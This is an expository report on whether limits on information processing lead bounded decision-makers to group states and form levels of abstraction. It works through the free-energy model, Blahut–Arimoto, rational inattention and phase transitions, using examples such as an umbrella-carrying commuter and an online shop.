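# Do Capacity Limits Create Levels of Abstraction? State Grouping and Hierarchy in Bounded Decision-Makers

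## The question and the terms it needs

In the study of decision-making, abstraction means treating different situations as if they were the same. Someone who wants to sit down ignores the colour and material of a chair because neither matters for sitting. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, argued that abstraction may result from having too little computation, because an agent that lacks the capacity to tell its situations apart has to respond to several of them in the same way. Psychologists and AI researchers have long regarded abstraction as a mark of intelligence, and have usually supposed instead that it takes extra work, since a mind or a machine must look at many particular things, find out which of their features do not matter, and sort them into groups.

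Their smallest example has two equally likely tasks. Each task has an action that earns 1 there and nothing in the other task, and a third action earns 0.7 in both. An agent with plenty of capacity checks which task it faces and earns 1 every time. An agent whose action cannot depend on the task would average 0.5 from either specialised action, so it does best to always take the 0.7 action. An observer who saw only its behaviour would conclude that it recognised one kind of task. Nobody told the agent to merge the two tasks, but the designer did supply the 0.7 action. The main difficulty in judging the idea is working out how much of the grouping comes from the capacity limit and how much from the way the designer set up the problem.

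"Limited capacity" here covers a slow processor, a short deadline or a small memory. Genewein and Braun also count small samples and noisy signals, which limit how closely behaviour can follow circumstances no matter how fast the machine is.

The study of such agents goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wanted to replace the all-calculating "economic man" with a chooser who has the information and computing power of a real organism. He used chess as an illustration, where sixteen moves in the middle game, eight a side, allow about 10²⁴ continuations. Simon tried two positions and needed fewer than 100 lines of play in each, because he looked for positions that were "clearly won" and didn't try to grade all the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, two research programmes grew out of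 this work. Many economists came to treat bounded rationality as constrained optimisation, in which people maximise utility once the resources used in deciding are counted. Simon cared more about how people search and when they stop, and his best-known proposal was satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a preset standard. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, an early attempt at a theory of the best design for a limited machine, objected that satisficing describes real agents but gives no general prescription for them.

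Genewein and Braun's approach is constrained optimisation. Their theory specifies the best a limited agent could do, but it leaves out the effort of finding that behaviour. This weakens the reversal somewhat. The older view was that discovering good groups takes a lot of effort, and that may still be true even if using them takes little.

### States, actions and bits

The world state w is the situation the agent faces, and the action a is what the agent does. The utility U(w,a) measures how good that action is in that state. For example, a commuter wakes to one of four kinds of weather, each with probability 1/4, and either carries an umbrella or leaves it at home.

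| World state | Utility of carrying it | Utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Downpour | 1 | 0 |
| Steady rain | 1 | 0 |
| Haze | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sunshine | 0 | 1 |

A policy, p(a|w), gives the probability of each action in each world state. The commuter's best policy is to carry the umbrella in both kinds of rain and leave it otherwise, which earns 0.9 on average.

To measure how much this policy demands of her, one needs entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty:

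H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, explain the formula by counting the ways N items can be dropped into bins. For large N, a given set of shares can come about in roughly 2 to the power N·H ways. Even shares can come about in far more ways than lopsided ones, so entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, and it falls to zero when one of them is certain. The four kinds of weather have an entropy of 2 bits. The commuter carries her umbrella on half of all mornings, so her actions have an entropy of 1 bit.

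Mutual information compares the uncertainty about the action before and after one learns the state:

I(W;A) = H(A) − H(A|W)

Here H(A|W) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once the state is known. When the commuter follows her best policy, this uncertainty is zero, so her information rate I(W;A), which psychologists call policy complexity, is 1 bit. If she always carries the umbrella, the rate is zero and her average utility drops to 0.6. The rate is also zero if she tosses a coin each morning, because her actions, though they vary as much as before, no longer depend on the weather.

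### Exact and lossy grouping

A state abstraction groups world states that the agent treats as the same. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) write it as a function φ from the original states to a smaller set of abstract ones. If φ maps two states to the same abstract state, an agent following a policy defined on the abstract states chooses actions the same way in both.

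Such a grouping is exact when the states in each group are interchangeable for choosing an action. Downpour and steady rain are interchangeable because each action has the same utility in both. The grouping would still be exact if only the differences in utility between actions matched. If a downpour lowered the commuter's utility by 5 units whether or not she had the umbrella, she would still have no reason to distinguish it from steady rain. Soltanalian (2026), in *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World*, removes such constant offsets for this reason when working out what a finite memory must keep for later decisions.

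Lossy grouping merges states that differ. If the commuter treats haze as rain, she loses 0.2 on a quarter of her mornings, and her average falls from 0.9 to 0.85. Abel and colleagues think practical agents will mostly have to accept such losses, because often no two situations are exactly alike, and establishing exact equality can require solving the whole problem first. They therefore introduce a tolerance, ε, and let two states share a group if, for every action, the relevant values lie within ε of each other. A larger ε permits coarser groups.

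When one decision leads to another, merging states can cause problems that a table of immediate utilities does not show. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an abstraction merges two states that lead to different places. What happens next then depends on how the agent reached the merged state, but the merged description no longer includes that information.

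Whether a grouping is exact can also depend on the agent. In *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, Nixon (2026) merges two histories of observations whenever no controller from a fixed class, with at most m internal memory nodes, could tell them apart. Merging them does not reduce the reward that agents in that class can get, provided that their reward depends only on what they observe and do, but an agent with more memory might have used the difference between the histories.

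### A price on information and a limit on symbols

One way to model a capacity limit is to subtract 1/β units of utility for every unit of information, I(W;A), that the agent uses, so a low β means a tightly limited agent. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), a work in economic theory, describes the agent at the low extreme of β as a creature of habit that can only carry out its default, and at the high extreme as the perfect maximiser of the textbooks. An upper bound on the information rate has much the same effect as this penalty.

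The other way is to cap the number of internal symbols the agent may use, which is the size of its codebook. *Bins* (Whitmeyer, 2026) studies the case of at most k messages and gives a practical reason to count them. People have to learn, remember and consistently apply each category, so even a label they seldom use takes effort, but it adds very little to a per-bit penalty.

The two limits affect the commuter differently. A codebook of two symbols doesn't reduce her utility, because her best policy needs only "take it" and "leave it". A penalty on information does affect her, but it doesn't lead her to sort the weather into distinct groups. If she treats haze exactly as rain, she uses 0.81 bits and gets a utility of 0.85. If she instead carries the umbrella with probability 0.99 in either kind of rain, 0.4 in haze and 0.03 in sunshine, she uses 0.64 bits and gets a utility of 0.87. The second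 policy gives her more utility for less information, and it places haze in neither group.

The same contrast appears in research on the information bottleneck, a method that compresses data while keeping what is relevant to some other variable. The method restricts mutual information but sets no explicit limit on the number of clusters, as *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information* (2016) points out. In *The deterministic information bottleneck*, Strouse and Schwab (2016) showed that penalizing mutual information gives soft groups, in which a state belongs partly to several, while penalizing the entropy of the compressed description gives hard ones.

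The figure of 0.64 bits is an average that a code can approach over a long run of repeated decisions, although no single message is that short. Soltanalian therefore treats the number of messages available on a single occasion as a separate resource.

### Three things called a hierarchy

Writers on this subject use "hierarchy" for at least three different arrangements, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

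Groupings of states can be nested, with every finer group lying wholly inside one coarser group. Whitmeyer illustrates this with an online bookshop, where the children's books category contains geography and cultures, which contains "Explore the World", which contains Mexico. But the best groupings of different sizes don't always nest. If a temperature sensor's readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100 degrees, and bins are chosen to minimise the average squared error, the best two bins meet at 50. The best three meet at about 33 and 67, so the middle one straddles the old boundary. Whitmeyer proves, under a regularity assumption, that every undominated summary with at most k messages has a hierarchical form, where "undominated" means that no other summary within the cap is at least as good for every decision and better for some. But the theorem counts even a single round of division as hierarchical,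 and it covers one summary at one vocabulary size, so it does not imply that the best summaries for a particular purpose at two different sizes will nest.

A layered decision system divides processing into stages. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, give the example of a general practitioner who narrows the options by deciding which specialist a patient should see. The specialist then chooses the treatment. This arrangement needs only one rough grouping of patients, not several nested ones.

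A planner can also build a plan from subgoals, which are intermediate states it aims for on the way to its goal. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by human cognition*, mentions lemmas, which a mathematician proves to help prove a theorem. Such a plan orders steps in time, and a planner could follow it without grouping any states together.

### The thesis in three parts

Aenugu also gives a recent statement of the strong form of the thesis, that our cognitive limits push us to arrange concepts in efficient hierarchies. Aenugu supports this with a calculation. Searching N concepts one by one takes on the order of N steps. If working memory holds only C concepts at a time, one can arrange them in about log N / log C levels and search at most C items at each level. With 1,000 concepts and room for ten, that makes three levels and at most 30 steps.

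The saving is real, but it presupposes that somebody has already sorted the concepts so well that each label leads to the right branch. And a searcher with unlimited memory would save just as much by using the same tree. So the calculation is a good reason to want a hierarchy and a poor reason to think that a capacity limit will create one. The thesis runs together three claims that could fail separately:

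1. Capacity limits produce groups of states that the agent treats alike.
2. The groups form distinct levels, each of which remains the best grouping over a range of β.
3. The levels form a hierarchy without further assumptions.

Even the claim about groups needs testing. Suppose there are four equally likely states, each with its own best action, which earns 1 in that state and 0 in the others. As the penalty on information rises, the best policy picks the right action less often and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three. Its responses to the four states grow more alike, but no two become identical until the agent ignores the state altogether, so no intermediate groups form. A cap on the number of symbols would make the claim trivially true, because an agent that assigns one of three symbols to each of four states must give at least two states the same symbol. Grouping is a finding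 rather than an assumption only when the agent faces a penalty on information and could have blurred its responses instead.

Whether distinct levels form is a separate question, because an agent's behaviour could also coarsen gradually as β falls. Genewein and colleagues found plateaus with sharp transitions between them in a simulated shop that recommends products. But they had given the shop the option of recommending the best-seller of a category or super-category, and had assigned a utility to each. The plateaus and sharp transitions may be due as much to these options and utilities as to the capacity limit.

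For hierarchy, the answer depends mostly on the words "without further assumptions". In the analysis by Genewein and colleagues, the layered medical system is worthwhile only under two further assumptions, that the first stage uses fewer resources to process information than the second and that it has few symbols available. More generally, information theory can specify what a good representation preserves, but it largely leaves open how concepts relate to one another inside it, as *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) observes. That organisation may have to come from elsewhere, possibly from the world itself. Simon observed that many complex systems already consist of loosely connected parts within parts. In such a world, a tightly limited agent might well form hierarchical groups, but so might an unlimited agent that had learned how its world is structured.

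## Optimal choice when information has a price

An agent that has to pay for information needs something to fall back on when it buys none. Genewein and Braun's model therefore gives it a default, p₀(a), which is the probability of each action before the agent takes its situation into account. In world state w the agent can move from this default to a policy p(a|w) that suits the state better, and it pays for the distance it moves. The model measures that distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

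D(p‖p₀) = Σ p(a|w) ln [p(a|w) / p₀(a)]

The divergence is zero if the agent keeps to its default, and it grows as the agent favours actions that the default seldom takes. If the default is a fair coin toss between two actions and the agent settles firmly on one of them, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. That is 1 bit in the natural units, or nats, that go with the exponentials below. In each state the agent maximises its expected utility minus the price of moving:

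Σ p(a|w) U(w,a) − (1/β) D(p‖p₀)

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derived the logarithm in this cost from three requirements. The cost of bringing about an event should depend only on the event's probability, it should be higher for rarer events, and narrowing the possibilities in two stages should cost as much as doing it in one. Only a cost proportional to −log p satisfies all three. They illustrate this with a gas molecule in a box at constant temperature, where a piston must do work proportional to −log p to confine the molecule to a fraction p of the box. Turning a train round to face north fixes as many bits as confining the molecule to half the box but takes far more energy, and the price 1/β accounts for that difference.

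The requirement about stages matters most for hierarchy. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) studies a wider family of cost functions, under which an agent may lower its total cost by splitting a decision into a coarse choice followed by a fine one. Under the Kullback–Leibler cost, the costs of the stages add up to exactly the cost of the single step. So if a hierarchy helps the agent in Genewein and Braun's model, the benefit must come from something other than the splitting.

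The policy that maximises the objective is

p(a|w) = p₀(a) exp(βU(w,a)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ p₀(a) exp(βU(w,a))

Z(w) only makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, call it p\* and use its formula to replace the utilities in the objective. The objective for any policy p then becomes

(1/β) ln Z(w) − (1/β) D(p‖p\*)

The agent cannot influence the first term, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when p equals p\*. The best policy is therefore worth (1/β) ln Z(w) after subtracting the information penalty. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) gives the same result, averaged over the states. In effect, the agent reweights each action in its default policy by exp(βU). At β = 2, one extra unit of utility multiplies an action's odds by about 7.4.

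### Choosing the default

Genewein and Braun then let the agent choose its default as well, with the restriction that one default must serve for all states. The average divergence splits into two parts:

Σ p(w) D(p(a|w)‖p₀) = I(W;A) + D(p(a)‖p₀)

Here p(a) is how often the agent takes each action overall. For a given policy, the default p₀(a) affects only the last term, which is zero when p₀(a) = p(a). The best default is therefore the agent's own average behaviour, and the agent then maximises expected utility minus (1/β) I(W;A). With this default, the penalty on the information rate is the same as the penalty for departing from the default.

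The solution has to satisfy two equations at once:

p(a|w) = p(a) exp(βU(w,a)) / Z(w)

p(a) = Σ p(w) p(a|w)

The best policy depends on the default, and the default is the average of the policy over the states. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, from information theory, finds both by alternating between them. It starts with an initial guess for the default, computes the best policy for it, averages that policy over the states to get a new default, and repeats. For the commuter with the umbrella, with β = 4 and an even starting default, the default probability of carrying the umbrella rises from 50 to 57, 59 and then 60 per cent, where it settles. The resulting policy is the blurred one described earlier.

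The algorithm approaches the best attainable value as long as the first guess gives some probability to every action that the solution needs, because an action that starts at zero probability stays there. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) alternates updates of this kind to group states and actions together.

When β is very large, the penalty for using information is close to zero and the agent takes the best action in every state. It still doesn't distinguish between states when doing so wouldn't raise its utility. Genewein and Braun show this with an agent that colours cells on a three-by-three grid. In one task the best patterns have four coloured cells and leave a row and a column white, while in another any four coloured cells will do. At β = 10 the agent uses the first task's best patterns for both tasks, because using extra patterns for the second would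 raise its information rate without raising its utility.

As β approaches zero, the agent does the same thing in every state. It follows a fixed default, however bad, but if the default is optimised, it takes whichever action has the highest average utility. The commuter would then always carry her umbrella.

Between these limits, each value of β gives an information rate and the highest average utility that any agent could reach at that rate. These points form a curve of utility against information rate. The commuter's blurred policy lies on the curve, while the policy of treating haze exactly as rain lies below it. The slope at each point equals the price of information, and the curve flattens as the rate rises because the agent makes the most useful distinctions first.

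### The two-task example

These equations give an exact solution to the example of the two equally likely tasks, each with its own specialised action, and the shared action that earns 0.7 in both. (Genewein and Braun's version has a fourth action that earns nothing in either task, and the agent never uses it.)

Suppose the agent uses only the two specialised actions. By symmetry its default gives each a probability of one half, so Z(w) is (1 + exp β)/2 in both tasks, and the policy is worth (1/β) ln((1 + exp β)/2) after costs. An agent that uses only the shared action pays nothing and keeps 0.7. The two policies are equally good when

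ln((1 + exp β)/2) = 0.7β

Apart from β = 0, the only solution is β ≈ 1.80. The price 1/β is then about 0.55, which is where an abrupt transition occurs in Genewein and Braun's simulation.

A mixture of all three actions might seem likely to beat both policies, but it never does. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the economic literature, give a test for whether a default is optimal. For each action one computes

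Σ p(w) exp(βU(w,a)) / Z(w)

This is the factor by which one more round of Blahut–Arimoto would multiply the action's probability. At the optimum it equals 1 for every action in use and is at most 1 for the others. If the agent uses the specialised actions, the factor for the shared action is exp(0.7β) divided by (1 + exp β)/2, which exceeds 1 only when β is below 1.80. If the agent uses the shared action, the factor for each specialised action is the reciprocal, which exceeds 1 only when β is above 1.80.

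| β | What the agent does | Rate (bits) | Average utility | Utility after paying for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always takes the shared action | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Just above 1.80 | Picks the right specialised action 86% of the time | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Picks it 95% of the time | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 5 | Picks it 99% of the time | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 100 | Picks it every time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

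The 86 per cent is the value of exp β / (1 + exp β) at the switching point. There the agent earns 0.86 minus 0.16 for the 0.41 bits it uses, which is the same net payoff it would get by ignoring the task. At any higher price, it stops responding to the task.

At exactly the switching price, all mixtures of the two policies are equally good. In Genewein and Braun's plot, the entropy of the actions jumps to 1.585 bits at this point, which means that the agent takes all three actions equally often. All three actions have the same growth factor there, so an algorithm that starts them with equal probabilities leaves them equal.

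The jump also depends on giving information a price rather than capping it. Under a hard cap of 0.2 bits, the agent's best policy is one of the tied mixtures. It takes the shared action about half the time and chooses between the specialised ones otherwise, for an average utility of about 0.78. As the cap tightens towards zero, the share of the shared action rises smoothly to one. A cap and a price lead to the same curve of best utility against rate, which is straight between 0 and 0.41 bits. A gradually rising price makes the agent jump across this straight stretch, whereas a cap can place it at any point along the stretch.

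The grouping depends on the utilities the designer chose as well as on the tightness of the limit. If the shared action earned 0.5 or less, the agent would never switch to it, and its responses would only become gradually less dependent on the state as β fell, as in the earlier example with four states. The switch comes at β ≈ 0.82 if the shared action earns 0.6, and at β ≈ 6.9 if it earns 0.9.

### Choosing by drawing samples

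*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes how an agent can follow the best policy by trial and error instead of calculating it from the formula. The agent draws a candidate action at random from its default and accepts it with probability exp(β[U(w,a) − U\*]), where U\* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the candidate, it draws another. The accepted action has exactly the probabilities that the formula gives. Because the agent judges each candidate separately, it doesn't have to compare every option with every other, and it can examine several at the same time.

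A higher β makes the agent choosier, so it searches for longer, needing exp(βU\*)/Z(w) draws on average. Suppose 1,000 actions are equally likely under the default, and one earns 1 while the rest earn 0. At β = 5 the agent makes about 129 draws on average and picks the good action 13 per cent of the time. At β = 10 it makes about 957 draws and picks it 96 per cent of the time.

β therefore stands for a search budget, though it isn't itself a count of samples. The number of draws also depends on how common good actions are. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options whose utilities were spread between 0 and 1, and found that search effort grew roughly in proportion to β. The number of options makes no difference in their theory if the mix of good and bad ones stays the same.

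This procedure is close to Simon's satisficing, since the agent stops at the first acceptable option. Simon's proposal and the constrained optimisation that economists preferred to it can thus produce the same behaviour. But the sampler must know U\*. Setting its target too high only wastes draws, while setting it too low makes the sampler accept mediocre options too readily and depart from the best policy. A limited agent in an unfamiliar situation may not know the best attainable utility.

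The sampling picture also shows that the theoretical cost is only loosely tied to actual effort. Genewein and colleagues prove that the number of draws can't be lower than the exponential of the divergence. In the two-task example, just above the switch, this lower bound is 1.3 draws and the sampler needs 1.7. They regard mutual information in general as a lower bound for any implementation and concede that the actual effort a particular mechanism requires can be hard to determine. The price 1/β then has to account for whatever makes that mechanism slow or wasteful, and a researcher usually can't determine it by examining the hardware.

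### Where the model came from

The mathematics is older than its use to explain abstraction. In *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, Shannon (1959) asked how far a message can be compressed if the receiver tolerates some errors. He assigned a penalty, called distortion, to reproducing letter i as letter j, and showed that a function R(d) gives the information rate needed to keep the average distortion at d. This result is the basis of rate-distortion theory. Shannon's problem becomes the one that Genewein and Braun solve if world states replace the original letters, actions replace the reproduced letters, and negative utility replaces distortion.

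Economists reached the same problem by another route. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite capacity. He found that this constraint can have much the same effect in economic models as a cost of adjusting one's behaviour. Sims imposed a hard cap on mutual information, whereas the standard model in the review by Maćkowiak and colleagues gives it a price, λ, which corresponds to 1/β. The agent in that model first picks a signal to observe and then acts on it. Distinguishing two signals that lead to the same action would add cost without benefit, so each action needs only one signal, and the signals can be dropped from the mathematics.

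The economists' agent doesn't know the state and must spend resources to learn about it, whereas Genewein and Braun's agent knows which task it faces and must spend resources to adapt its behaviour. Both follow the same formula, so an observer who finds that someone's choices fit it cannot tell whether that person failed to notice a difference between two situations or noticed it but lacked the resources to act on it. Failing to notice the difference is closer to abstraction in the ordinary sense. An agent that does notice it could represent the two situations separately and still respond to both in the same way.

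*The information bottleneck method* directly inspired Genewein and Braun. The method builds on rate-distortion theory, but the researcher chooses which variable is relevant instead of supplying a table of errors, much as the designer of a decision problem has to supply the utilities. An early application grouped English words by meaning.

Ortega and Braun's thermodynamic account provided both the objective and the name "free energy". In physics, free energy is the energy in a system that can do useful work. Here it is the agent's utility minus a penalty for the information it uses. Gottwald and Braun distinguish this quantity from the variational free energy in active inference theories of the brain, which measures how far an agent's beliefs and policies deviate from a reference model. Evidence for one is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

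### The cost of finding the default

The model penalizes the agent for departing from its default but assumes it already has the best possible one. Genewein and Braun acknowledge that the computation needed to find this default is "not part of the current framework". The omission matters because the default contains much of the abstraction. In the two-task example, an agent that has learned always to take the shared action no longer needs to look at the task.

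The computation that the model leaves out can be large. Each round of Blahut–Arimoto goes through the utility of every action in every state, while a perfect maximiser needs to go through that table only once. For the two-task agent at β = 1, whose final policy uses no information, the algorithm starts with equal probabilities and takes about 66 rounds before the shared action makes up 99 per cent of the default. At β = 1.7, closer to the switch, it takes about 344. During those rounds the algorithm keeps computing separate policies for the two tasks, even though the finished agent uses the same policy for both. The work of forming groups happens before the first decision that the model describes.

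Ortega and colleagues answer a more general form of this objection. If an agent had to weigh the resources its deliberation uses, the weighing would use resources too, and so would accounting for that, without end. They propose that the agent just tries to maximise utility, runs out of resources at a moment it couldn't foresee, and acts on the best answer it has so far, without ever doing such a calculation. To an observer, it then looks as if the agent had deliberately traded utility against the resources used in thinking.

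This works well for the agent that draws samples, which never has to compute a divergence, but it doesn't explain where the agent got a good default. An agent that starts from a poor default and is soon interrupted will usually act poorly, and it doesn't learn from the interruption which situations to treat alike.

Because the best default is the agent's own average behaviour, an agent might approximate half of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm through experience, by keeping track of its actions and gradually making the frequent ones more habitual. Genewein and colleagues offer a sample-based version of the algorithm and try it on a toy problem. In discussing layered systems, they also point out that an agent can store and reuse the results of earlier computation, which spreads the work over many decisions. That saving depends on the tasks staying much the same. When the utilities change, the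 old default may group the wrong situations together. They leave the analysis of changing tasks to future work.

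## When separate levels of abstraction appear

The two-task agent either merges its tasks or keeps them apart, so it has only one abstraction available. Genewein and colleagues simulated an online shop to find out whether a limit on information could produce several levels. The shop registers a purchase and recommends another product. There are 13 possible purchases. The electrical goods are computers (laptop, monitor, game pad) and small appliances (coffee machine, vacuum cleaner, electric toothbrush). The food and cooking section has fruit (grapes, strawberries, limes) and baking (pancake mix, baking soda, baker's yeast, muffin cups).

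For each purchase, recommending one specific product earns a utility of 3, such as coffee capsules for a coffee machine or cream for strawberries. Recommending that product after any other purchase earns nothing. The shop can also recommend the bestseller in the purchase's category, which earns 2.2, or in its super-category, which earns 1.6. There are 19 possible recommendations: 13 specific products, four category bestsellers and two super-category bestsellers.

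When Genewein and colleagues raised β, the entropy of the recommendations, H(A), stayed flat for a while, rose steeply, and went flat again. Along each plateau, the shop draws on a fixed set of recommendations but picks the suitable one more reliably as H(A|W) falls. At each steep transition, the set changes and average utility rises abruptly. Most plateaus correspond to a level of abstraction. The shop treats all customers alike when β is close to zero, then distinguishes super-categories, then categories, and finally single purchases.

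At β = 1.3, the shop mostly recommends category bestsellers. Someone who bought grapes then has exactly the same chance of getting each recommendation as someone who bought limes, so the shop strictly groups the two purchases rather than just responding to them similarly. Genewein and colleagues note that the last three purchases still get specific recommendations, but they don't explain this exception.

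### When an action comes into use

A level begins when its actions come into use and ends when others displace them. The test for an optimal default, described earlier, determines when this happens. An action stays unused as long as

Σ p(w) exp(βU(w,a)) / Z(w) ≤ 1

Z(w) is large in states where the agent's current actions already have high utility. The agent therefore adopts a new action for its high utility in states where the current ones do poorly, and its average utility can be ordinary. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, compare this to a new product entering a market. To test a new action, one solves the problem without it, puts the solution into the sum, and checks whether the result exceeds 1.

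Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, interprets the condition as a test of marginal gain. If the sum exceeds 1, the agent would benefit from shifting a little probability towards the action. The payoff is a concave function of the default, so it has no separate peaks, and if no small shift helps, no large one does either.

### Three levels or two

The following calculation, which is original to this report, applies the test to a more regular shop. The shop has 16 equally likely purchases in four categories of four, and the categories are grouped into two super-categories of two. The utilities are still 3, 2.2 and 1.6, and an unsuitable recommendation has a utility of 0.

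Suppose the shop uses only the recommendations of one level. There are K of them, it uses them equally often, and each earns u in its own group. Whatever the customer bought, one recommendation suits and K − 1 don't, so

Z = (exp(βu) + K − 1) / K

and the level is worth (1/β) ln Z after the shop has paid for information. K and u are 2 and 1.6 for super-categories, 4 and 2.2 for categories, and 16 and 3 for specific items. Using the recommendations of a level equally often is the best the shop can do with them, because they are interchangeable and the payoff is concave. If the shop mixes levels, its Z is a weighted average of the separate ones and can't exceed the largest. Except at a tie, then, the shop does best with a single level.

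| β | Super-category bestsellers | Category bestsellers | Specific items, 16 purchases | Specific items, 8 purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| 1.3 | 1.16 | 1.26 | 1.07 | 1.50 |
| 2.0 | 1.27 | 1.52 | 1.63 | 1.97 |

With 16 purchases the best level changes twice. Super-categories and categories tie when

exp(2.2β) − 1 = 2[exp(1.6β) − 1]

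which happens at β ≈ 0.97. Categories and specific items tie when

exp(3β) − 1 = 4[exp(2.2β) − 1]

which happens at β ≈ 1.71. The entry test gives the same values. For a shop that uses the super-category bestsellers, the sum for a category bestseller is simply the category level's Z divided by the super-category level's Z, and it passes 1 at the tie.

There are three levels, with H(A) at 1, 2 and 4 bits on their plateaus. At the first switch, the share of suitable recommendations drops from 82 to 74 per cent because the shop must pick one of four instead of one of two. But a suitable recommendation earns more, so average utility rises from 1.32 to 1.62. The information rate more than doubles, from 0.33 to 0.75 bits. At the second switch it jumps from 1.55 to 3.28 bits, so the shop never uses a rate in between, such as 2.5 bits, whatever the price of information.

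Halving the stock leaves two purchases in each category and eight in all, with the same utilities. The shop now needs less information to pick the right specific item, so specific items overtake category bestsellers at β ≈ 0.74. Category bestsellers don't overtake super-category bestsellers until β ≈ 0.97, so they are not the best choice at any β. The shop instead switches directly from super-category bestsellers to specific items at β ≈ 0.83, where both are worth 1.05 and category bestsellers would be worth 1.01.

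In both shops, a small change in what a category bestseller earns would change whether the middle level appears. It would appear with eight purchases if a category bestseller earned more than about 2.26, and disappear with 16 if one earned less than about 2.05. An observer who knew only how tight the limit was could not tell whether to expect two levels or three.

The original 13 purchases are less regular, because baking has four members and the other categories have three. If all purchases are equally likely, the entry test predicts the following sequence:

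- Below β ≈ 0.10 the shop recommends the food bestseller to everybody, since food accounts for seven of the 13 purchases.
- It then uses both super-category bestsellers. From β ≈ 0.67 the baking bestseller gradually joins them, because the largest category repays a recommendation of its own soonest.
- At β ≈ 0.97 the four category bestsellers take over completely.
- At β ≈ 1.33 the three smaller categories give way to specific items, and baking follows at β ≈ 1.71.

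This agrees with the general picture Genewein and colleagues report, and it puts β = 1.3 near the upper end of the range for categories. It doesn't account for their exception. The last three purchases in their table are all baking goods, which should be the last to get specific recommendations.

They also report that as β rises, the shop's payoff after information costs makes sharp steps and sometimes falls, which can't happen in an exact solution. A higher β lowers the cost of information, so the shop could keep its old policy and do at least as well, which means the best payoff never falls. It doesn't jump either, because the old and new levels are worth the same at the point where the shop switches. Some features of the published curves therefore probably come from the computation, perhaps from stopping the algorithm early or from mixing bits with nats. The plateaus don't depend on that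 computation, since the entry test gives them without any simulation.

### Gradual splits and sudden switches

Physicists call an abrupt change like this a phase transition, as when water freezes. Such transitions were already known in data clustering. Rose (1998), in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, describes a method that starts at a high "temperature", where every data point belongs equally to all clusters, and cools slowly. As the temperature falls, clusters split and their effective number grows. Rose shows that this process is equivalent to computing Shannon's rate-distortion function. Temperature corresponds to 1/β, data points to world states, and cluster centers to actions. *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization*, a thesis on the method, treats the successive splits as a hierarchy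 of fuzzy clusterings.

The smallest possible case shows how a split begins. Take two equally common data points at −1 and +1, and let the cost of representing a point be the squared distance to its representative. At a low β a single representative at 0 serves both points. For a new representative at a small distance y from 0, the sum in the entry test is approximately

1 + β(2β − 1)y²

This exceeds 1 only when β is above 0.5. The best policy treats the two points alike up to that value, after which the single representative splits into two. These move apart gradually as β increases, reaching about −0.66 and +0.66 at β = 0.6.

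The designers of the shop added a compromise action, but here the midpoint can serve as one, because squared distance makes it a tolerable representative of both points and the method can place representatives anywhere. Levels can therefore appear without a designer listing them, provided that the error measure makes some responses reasonably good for several states at once.

The information bottleneck has similar transitions. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, gradually increased the weight on prediction relative to compression and saw sudden jumps in prediction accuracy. They show that at these transitions the compressed representation begins to capture new classes. Their theory predicted when the transitions would occur for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and it predicted the most prominent ones for the small photographs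 of CIFAR10. Human labellers had supplied the classes in both datasets, so the method determined only the order in which they appeared.

The two-point example splits gradually, while the regular shop switches all at once. Agmon (2022), in *Root Tracking for Rate-Distortion*, explains that both happen in rate-distortion problems. An action's probability can shrink continuously to zero as β falls, or one set of actions can replace another at a single value of β where the two are equally good. Agmon illustrates both with a single problem, which is the two-task example with one task arising 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent.

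The entry test gives a different result for this version than for equal tasks. Below β ≈ 0.91 the agent always takes the shared action. Above that, it gradually begins to use the specialised action for the more common task, which makes up 28 per cent of its choices by β ≈ 1.80. The agent then stops using the shared action, which until then made up the other 72 per cent, and divides its choices 64 to 36 between the two specialised actions. With equal tasks the agent treated both alike up to β ≈ 1.80, so a modest difference in how often the tasks arise ends the grouping at about half that value.

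The best policy is also harder to find near a transition. Agmon, Benger and colleagues (2021) prove in *Critical Slowing Down Near Topological Transitions in Rate-Distortion Problems* that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm slows down sharply near a value of β at which the number of actions in use changes. In their example with four data points, the number of rounds rose about tenfold near each of three transitions. The algorithm slows down because an action about to enter or leave use has a score very close to 1 in the entry test, so each round barely changes its probability. If an agent learns its default by similar averaging over experience, it will take longest to settle at the values of β where one level replaces another.

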